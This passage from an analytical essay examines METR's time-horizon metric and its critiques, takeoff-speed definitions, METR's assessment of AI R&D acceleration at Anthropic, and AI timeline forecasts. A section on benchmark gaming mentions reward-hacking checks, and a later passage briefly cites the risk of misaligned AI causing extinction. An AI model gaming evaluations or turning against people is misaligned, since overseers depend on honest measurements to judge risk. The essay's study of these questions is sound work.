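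The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically too fast or too slow, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed attempts, although someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa had already acknowledged this choice and defended it, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

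The slope is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without tilting it. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only four months at the recent rate, or eight at the old one. An error that grows with task length would matter more because it would tilt the line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look too short and growth too slow. Kwa mentions a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who worries that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 because it has estimated the length of most long tasks instead of timing people on them.

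A reliable estimate of how fast the time horizon has grown does not settle how it will grow in the future. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched existing AI models about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa points out that in a timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one assumption about how quickly growth in the horizon will accelerate can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

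### Few tasks and the risk of gaming

In December 2025 the LessWrong author shash42 objected that the most closely watched estimates rested on little evidence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours that year, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Completing one or two more of them could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

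METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded about 60% of the time at tasks of one to two hours. It had failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. According to shash42, that range contained only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Anthropic may have avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons, in which case that choice would have shortened its measured horizon.

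METR had also published descriptions of many of the tasks. A developer that wanted a higher score could generate similar problems or buy them from a data supplier, then train on them. Even without intending to game the measure, companies train on the kind of work METR tests because they want to sell models that are good at software and machine learning. The horizon may then rise faster than ability at other work. METR keeps some tasks private and its reviewers check for reward hacking, but these are partial defences. Kwa concedes that developers can train on anything a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which Kwa thinks is hard to achieve.

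Another criticism was that the logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. shash42 recovered much the same trend from each model's overall success rate, without using information about which tasks it had solved. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves produce the same trend, and posted an example. Another reader removed the tasks that take people less than a minute, which shash42 suspected of causing the pattern. Average success still fell by about 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 before, although length explained only 51% of the variation, down from 83%. So the trend does not depend on the curve, but shash42 is right that the horizon contains little information beyond a success rate. Its advantage is that it converts the rate into a unit that people understand and that can carry over from one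 task suite to the next.

Other critics also asked for more and longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the chart hides how wide the confidence intervals are. Kwa says the suite was small because designing tasks and timing people on them were both very expensive, so METR did the least work it could to establish a sound result. The new suite partly meets the criticism, but the problem will grow with the horizon, because timing several professionals on week-long tasks costs far more than timing them on hour-long ones.

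### How the horizon compares with real work

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR chose the wrong headline result. The original paper scored its longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result because those tasks were more realistic, though he doubts it would have attracted as much attention. Those models are now old, so the 30% figure is no guide to current AI, but the objection to the choice of tasks still applies. METR accepts much of it. It reported the weaker results on messy tasks itself, and later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

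Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In one comparison, the extrapolated frontier reaches 26.7 hours, while the company figures imply 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening. If the lag were constant, a 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent rate.

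The exact ratios are doubtful. Naam's "METR" figures are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's own measurements of these models. The 80% standard also exaggerates the difference, just as broken tasks would ruin a 99% horizon. If more than a fifth of the requests at a company fail because the instructions were unclear or the task was impossible, the 80% horizon falls to zero however capable the AI is. Naam's evidence is still a strong reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, and it fits what METR found on its own judgement tasks and in other fields.

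### The case for and against making it the headline

People outside the field already use the time horizon, which a committee could not guarantee for a new number. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole tech world seems to hang on the latest update to METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The horizon also helps forecasters check their expectations against results. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that it might reach eight hours by August 2025. When GPT-5 fell well short, Greenblatt concluded that progress was faster than the historical rate but not much faster.

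The New York Times likened METR's time-horizon chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both trends depend on heavy spending by an industry and would not continue without it. Steinhardt compared the chart to the Keeling curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide, as a measurement that could orient strategy. Nguyen and Fithian point out that transistors and carbon dioxide are physical quantities, whereas a time horizon is an estimate that depends on a statistical model and can be improved. A part per million of carbon dioxide also means the same today as it did in 1958, but METR has had to change its task suite twice in less than two years, and after each change an hour on the new suite may not equal an hour on the old one.

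The horizon does poorly on independent estimation. METR designs the tasks, recruits the people and runs the models. Nguyen and Fithian, Moss and ErnestScribbler all reanalysed METR's data, so they can find mistakes in the analysis but not in the tasks. The closest thing to a separate measurement is the companies' internal data, which gave horizons dozens of times shorter. When estimates of climate sensitivity disagreed, scientists could look for the error because they were all estimating one property of the same planet, but two horizons from different sets of tasks can both be correct. Other groups could jointly estimate METR's quantity only if the field first agreed which tasks should represent human work, and that choice would depend partly on what each user of the number cared about.

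A legal threshold based on the horizon would also be hard to defend. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. If the human times were wrong by a factor of 2.3, a model measured at 40 hours could really have a horizon of 17 hours or 92. Developers would also have a new reason to keep the result low. The measure is much better for showing a government that progress has sped up, because known errors in the human times can't easily explain a shift as large as the one from doubling every seven months to every 3.6 months.

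The horizon is a state indicator, like the concentration of carbon dioxide, so it cannot show why progress sped up or what would slow it down. To predict the effect of restricting chip supplies, a government would need to know how the horizon responds to compute, but the chart plots it only against release dates. Estimating the consequences of a given horizon also takes other evidence. Kwa explains that converting it into a research speed-up would require detailed records of how people spend their time when they work with AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the most informative evidence on that speed-up was confidential company material.

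## Takeoff speed and the acceleration of AI research

AI progress has sped up recently, probably partly because AI systems now do some of the research that produces better ones. Forecasters describe this process with two quantities. Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from one stated level of capability or impact to a much higher one. AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI progresses than it would if AI did no AI research. Takeoff speed mostly concerns the future, but researchers can already try to measure acceleration. METR published an estimate of it for Anthropic in November 2026.

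### Rival definitions of takeoff speed

The classic definition of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time AI takes to get from general intelligence to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both terms hard to define precisely and prefers to look at physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, takeoff speed would be the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields made in each calendar year.

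In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic by this definition, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Tom Davidson's 2023 model instead measures takeoff speed by the years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them.

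The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses milestones. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an Automated Coder, which can do all of a leading company's coding, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do the rest of the company's AI research too. The last milestone is superintelligence, an AI that is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as those humans are ahead of the median professional.

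These definitions can give opposite answers about the same events. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2026, a company automates coding in January 2028, and superintelligence follows in September 2028. Building factories and robots takes much longer, so world output takes from 2029 to 2033 to double and doesn't double within a single year until 2035.

| Definition | Result in this example |
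|---|---|
| AI Futures Model: from Automated Coder to superintelligence | 8 months, which is fast |
| Davidson: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 2 years 8 months |
| Christiano: whether a four-year doubling of output comes first | It does, so takeoff is slow |

A government told only that takeoff would be slow would be badly unprepared for September 2028. The starting point of takeoff can also vary. Cotra suspects that the people who expect general intelligence soonest often mean a milder version of it, which lengthens the takeoff that follows.

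### How research can speed itself up

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on the feedback between software and research, which a standard equation from the economics of growth describes. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and let L be research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·L^λ

The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better, and λ sets how much extra effort speeds up discovery. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β)·L^λ.

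While people do the research, research labor (L) grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, a company can run twice as many AI researchers each time its software efficiency (A) doubles. L is then proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. It measures the returns to software research. If r is above 1, successive doublings of efficiency get faster. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and with λ = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. The next table shows how this effect accumulates when the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement.

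| r (with β = 1) | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 years | 40 years |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.9 years | 9 months |

The threshold at r = 1 resembles a climate feedback fraction approaching 1, where a small error in the fraction becomes a large error in predicted warming. Climate scientists have good evidence that their feedback fraction is well below 1, partly because past climates did not run away. The problem is worse for AI because plausible values of r fall on both sides of the threshold, so researchers can't yet tell which behaviour to expect.

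Taken literally, the equation with r = 1.2 makes software infinitely good in under four years. Real software must have some limit, and r would presumably fall as developers approached it. The pace also depends on the individual values of λ and β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the first ten take 3.7 years instead of 2.9.

### Estimates of r and the need for chips

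In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on r in an essay for the research institute Forethought. Much of it came from Epoch AI researchers who had compared progress with effort in several kinds of software. Their central estimates included about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson argued that feedback from automated research could well overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden later modelled the resulting acceleration using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a geometric midpoint of 1.2.

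The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how fast AI software has been improving. Suppose cumulative research effort doubled one and a half times a year. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year, which is two doublings, r would be 1.3, but if they became only twice as efficient, it would be 0.7. Both rates are within the range of published estimates of algorithmic progress.

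These calculations also ignore the compute that researchers need for experiments. If AI multiplied the workforce a hundredfold but the company had no more chips, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for compute. How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If it is above 1, a company can largely make up for scarce compute with more labour. If it is near zero, extra researchers add little without more compute.

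Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model counted research compute in absolute terms and gave an elasticity of about 2.6, so labour could easily replace compute. Their other model measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the best current models. Because those models had grown so much, the same chips could run far fewer such experiments, and the elasticity came out at roughly zero. The same data therefore support either a software explosion or a hard limit set by the supply of chips, depending on how compute is measured.

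The choice depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale, which supports the version with near-zero elasticity. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that coding agents for top researchers at OpenAI cost up to $23,000 a day. But if AI has already accelerated progress at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute, as METR believes, compute cannot yet be a very tight limit.

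### A model with 33 parameters and a model with eight

The AI Futures Model simulates AI progress in three stages. AI first automates coding, then develops research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the last stage, it improves itself without human researchers. Faster coding helps less and less as experiments run short of compute, so the outcome depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce. In some simulations, AI advances from the Superhuman AI Researcher level to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration stops until the company obtains more compute.

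Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a 26% chance from the model that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. The 17-point increase in the three-year figure gives an idea of how much the forecast still depends on judgement, even though the model has 33 parameters.

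Thomas Kwa counted those parameters and built a simpler alternative with eight, which METR published in February 2026. If f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute and S is software efficiency, then

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

When AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people work only on the rest, so the labour available for each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half of the tasks doubles the effective workforce, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

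Kwa made conservative assumptions, and the parameter ranges rule out a runaway software loop because, even near full automation, doubling software efficiency raises research output by less than 18%, while the next doubling needs at least 23% more research output. Software still improves greatly because companies keep adding chips and, for a few years, staff. In most simulations, research output reaches between 300 and 3,000 times its present level by 2035, with AI automating 99% of AI research in about 2032.

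Kwa's result depends most on β and on how much more effective compute it takes to automate further tasks. It depends little on the balance between labour and compute, because both grow quickly. The original AI Futures Model, by contrast, depended heavily on whether each doubling of METR's time horizon would be easier than the last, which Kwa thought nobody could determine precisely.

The AI Futures forecasters came to share much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In Kokotajlo's simple version, uplift is 2 today, the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. The excess must therefore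 grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. This milestone is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but estimates of today's uplift vary. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined acceleration at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Anthropic provided internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

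The main public evidence comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Comparing two slopes on the same index avoids the problem that index points are an arbitrary unit, but it assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would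 exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR took all this into account, along with evidence it could not publish, and judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because much research depends on judgement, where models are weaker.

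Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than measuring it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. New methods can speed up progress by themselves. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability metrics it tested, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models. To isolate AI's contribution, METR would need to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI assistance, and no company runs the experiment that would show this.

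Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7. This is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the increase in a 1.9-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a value that high in November below 4%. They responded by moving their dates sharply earlier and looking for errors in the model. The surprise should also reduce confidence in the model's later stages, for which there is even less evidence.

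Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The deleted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. METR did secure the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

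Even the public part of the case relies on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR could include those models. From the released models alone, a reader could argue that Anthropic made one unusually large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate.

### What one multiplier averages over

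"Twice as fast" can refer to research labour, software progress or overall capabilities, and the differences are large. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the speed-up in labour from METR's estimate. If growth in compute and better software had each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

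Researchers also need experiments to find better software. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, and compute grows no faster than before, a two- to threefold speed-up in software requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour, because the labour figure is the square of the software figure. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff report.

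Agreement with staff reports provides only limited support. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The calculation is also sensitive to the importance of labour. Cotra used an exponent of 0.5 for labour, but Kwa's model uses at most 0.35. At 0.35, a threefold acceleration in software would require a 23-fold speed-up in labour. If labour and compute cannot replace each other at all, no amount of extra labour would be enough.

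A tenfold speed-up would also be hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. In the model, that speed-up corresponds to automating 90% of research tasks, and Kwa had put the share in January 2026 at no more than 50%. Getting from 50% to 90% takes at least a 27-fold increase in effective compute, but the model's initial growth rate was only about 13-fold a year.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives yet another multiplier, this one based on output. It reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This figure may overstate progress, since AI can write longer programs than the job needs or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

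| What has sped up at Anthropic | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' work | About 12 | Informal staff reports |
| Researchers' work | About 10 | Cotra's calculation |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 | Company records |
| Progress on benchmarks | 1.9 | METR's analysis of internal scores |
| Progress on benchmarks, part due to AI | About 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues' calculation |

A multiplier also averages over different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs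 but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

As a rough illustration, suppose those success rates were the shares of each job that people no longer had to do. By Kwa's formula, monitoring would go 4.8 times as fast and writing serving code 1.3 times as fast. A team that used to divide its time equally between them would be about 2.1 times as fast overall. If it used to spend 80% of its time on serving code, the same agents would make it only 1.6 times as fast. Two companies with identical AI could therefore report different accelerations, and readers couldn't tell from either figure which job was holding the company back.

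### Acceleration thresholds in company policy

Anthropic already uses acceleration as a trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's commitments on dangerous capabilities. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

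The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so Anthropic does not have to calculate AI's exact share. But the threshold of 2 lies inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the choice of baseline could determine whether the acceleration meets it. The policy's baseline is the fastest rate before AI helped much. METR's baseline ran until October 2025, by which time AI may already have been helping, and a slower baseline would make the same recent progress look like a larger acceleration.

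Anthropic's public claim about how much AI was speeding up its research depended on a small difference. Its August 2026 risk report said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2, which readers of the public version would not have known. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

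METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

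OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set a fivefold threshold. One sign that AI self-improvement had reached the framework's most serious level was a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's twofold threshold gives an earlier warning. OpenAI's would be less likely to be crossed because of measurement error, but it would leave a company much less time to respond.

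### Acceleration as a headline parameter

There is a strong case that knowing how much AI research is accelerating would settle much of what decisions depend on. Cotra argues that disagreement about takeoff underlies disputes over whether one country could gain a decisive military advantage from AI, whether misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct, and whether slowing down is worthwhile. If AI progress doubles in speed, a government that planned to take four years to pass safety rules should expect eight years' worth of progress at the old pace before the rules take effect.

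Still, today's multiplier does not show whether next year's will be 2 or 10. That depends on r, on the supply of compute and on how well AI can replace experiments, and researchers have failed to estimate these quantities precisely. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The multiplier also does not show whether safety research has accelerated as much as capabilities research, or what the resulting models would do.

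The definition of acceleration needs work before the field could adopt it. Forecasters would have to agree on a baseline period and on whether to measure labour, software or overall progress. They would also need a common method for estimating what would have happened without AI, which will become harder as fewer companies have recent experience of working without it. Acceleration changes with each generation of models, so it cannot serve as a stable parameter like climate sensitivity. The closest counterpart to climate sensitivity is r, because it describes how strongly the system responds to its own improvement. But r may change with new research methods, and it describes a fully automated company that does not yet exist.

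Acceleration's main weakness as a headline parameter is the lack of independent evidence. Climate scientists can check one another's estimates against public satellite records, whereas almost all direct evidence on acceleration belongs to the companies being measured. A company close to its own safety threshold has a reason to estimate low, while one seeking investment has a reason to estimate high. An outside group can get enough access to contradict a company's public account, as METR did when its assessment found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report that the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI support giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. For acceleration to meet the standard of joint estimation, several such groups would have to measure several companies in the same way and publish enough for others to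 check the results.

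## Median timelines and the probability of catastrophe

People who ask how fast AI research is accelerating usually want to know when powerful AI will arrive and whether it will do terrible harm. Forecasters answer the first question with a timeline median, the date by which they give a defined milestone a 50% chance of being reached. They answer the second with a probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), the chance that AI causes a disaster such as human extinction, usually by a stated year.

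Median timelines and the probability of catastrophe both depend on guesses about investment, regulation and how people will react to danger, so neither is a property of AI in the way that climate sensitivity is a property of the climate. People can also change the outcome by acting on a forecast. If a government restricts training because superintelligence looks two years away, superintelligence may take five, and nobody will be able to tell whether the original forecast was wrong.

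### How wording changes the date

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

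The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every job were 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents were also asked about specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they were asked about all occupations, and thinking about those jobs may have brought to mind the difficulties of automating them.

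The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the researchers were given probabilities and supplied years, while the others were given years and supplied probabilities. For the task milestone, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the task date since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites these effects as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting general intelligence.

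The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer dates, from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave even odds of it happening by 2050, and superforecasters gave even odds by 2047.

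The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees this century. Without that assumption, the chance of agreement reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), roughly midway between 2050 and the experts' 75% date of 2065. The forecast also depends on how long the panel takes to agree, so an expert who expects AGI in 2040 but a long argument about whether it has arrived would give a date later than 2040.

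Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, nearly 2,000 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2033. Those forecasts used a different definition of AGI, with four conditions. A minister shown 2033 and 2050 could not tell how much of the 17-year difference came from disagreement about AI and how much from the definitions.

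Reports sometimes present one kind of number as another. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would judge, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". It reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" could still think it almost impossible that a majority would. The institute revised its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected.

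The exact wording of a forecasting question can also determine whether an event counts. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

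### One team's dates through a year of revisions

A single team can keep its definitions fixed, which makes changes in its forecasts easier to interpret. The AI Futures Project, for example, has repeatedly forecast when an "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding, will arrive. In December 2025, the team's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind its *AI 2027* scenario. The team said that better modelling, especially of how AI speeds up research, had changed its views more than new evidence had.

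Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, then had a median of late 2029. By April 2026 his median was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. The team now based its estimates on the leading AI company's revenue as well as on time horizons and coding uplift. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the parameters for each method, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

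Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic overtook those forecasts. The November update, however, gives most prominence to a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all of a company's AI research. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

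The November date of 2027 is about a year earlier than the April date of mid-2028, but it is for a harder milestone, so the implied date for the Automated Coder is earlier still. The November estimates also varied by method. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, while the team's full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's findings, gave February 2027.

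The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two forecasters' earlier medians for AGI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
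| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the older entries are approximate. For instance, Kokotajlo's figure for 2018 was reconstructed from a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040.

Newspapers made the changes of 2025 look larger than they were. The Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The team complained that several articles had compared its old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the mode, so switching from the mode to the median looks like a delay even if the forecaster has not changed their mind.

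### Whether the movement is a fault

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, but the forecast seemed out of date within weeks. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about half that long, and at least some of the time it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. One reason for the new guess was that people can often split a month-long project into shorter pieces, so an AI that could reliably do two-week tasks might handle far longer ones.

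METR's November result was about a working week. The January forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7 and the revised one too high by a factor of about 2.5, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Cotra was right that progress had been faster than expected but probably raised the forecast too far in response. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar surprise. Its experts expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

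A consistent forecaster may revise their probability often and by large amounts, but they can't predict the direction of the revisions in advance. Their current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the next piece of evidence. If they are at 50% and see an even chance that a report will raise this to 70%, they must also expect it to fall to 30% otherwise.

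Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians do reasonably well by this standard, because they moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic looks worse. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many people were making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If so, forecasters could have predicted the direction of the change. Mowshowitz also thinks some people overreacted, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

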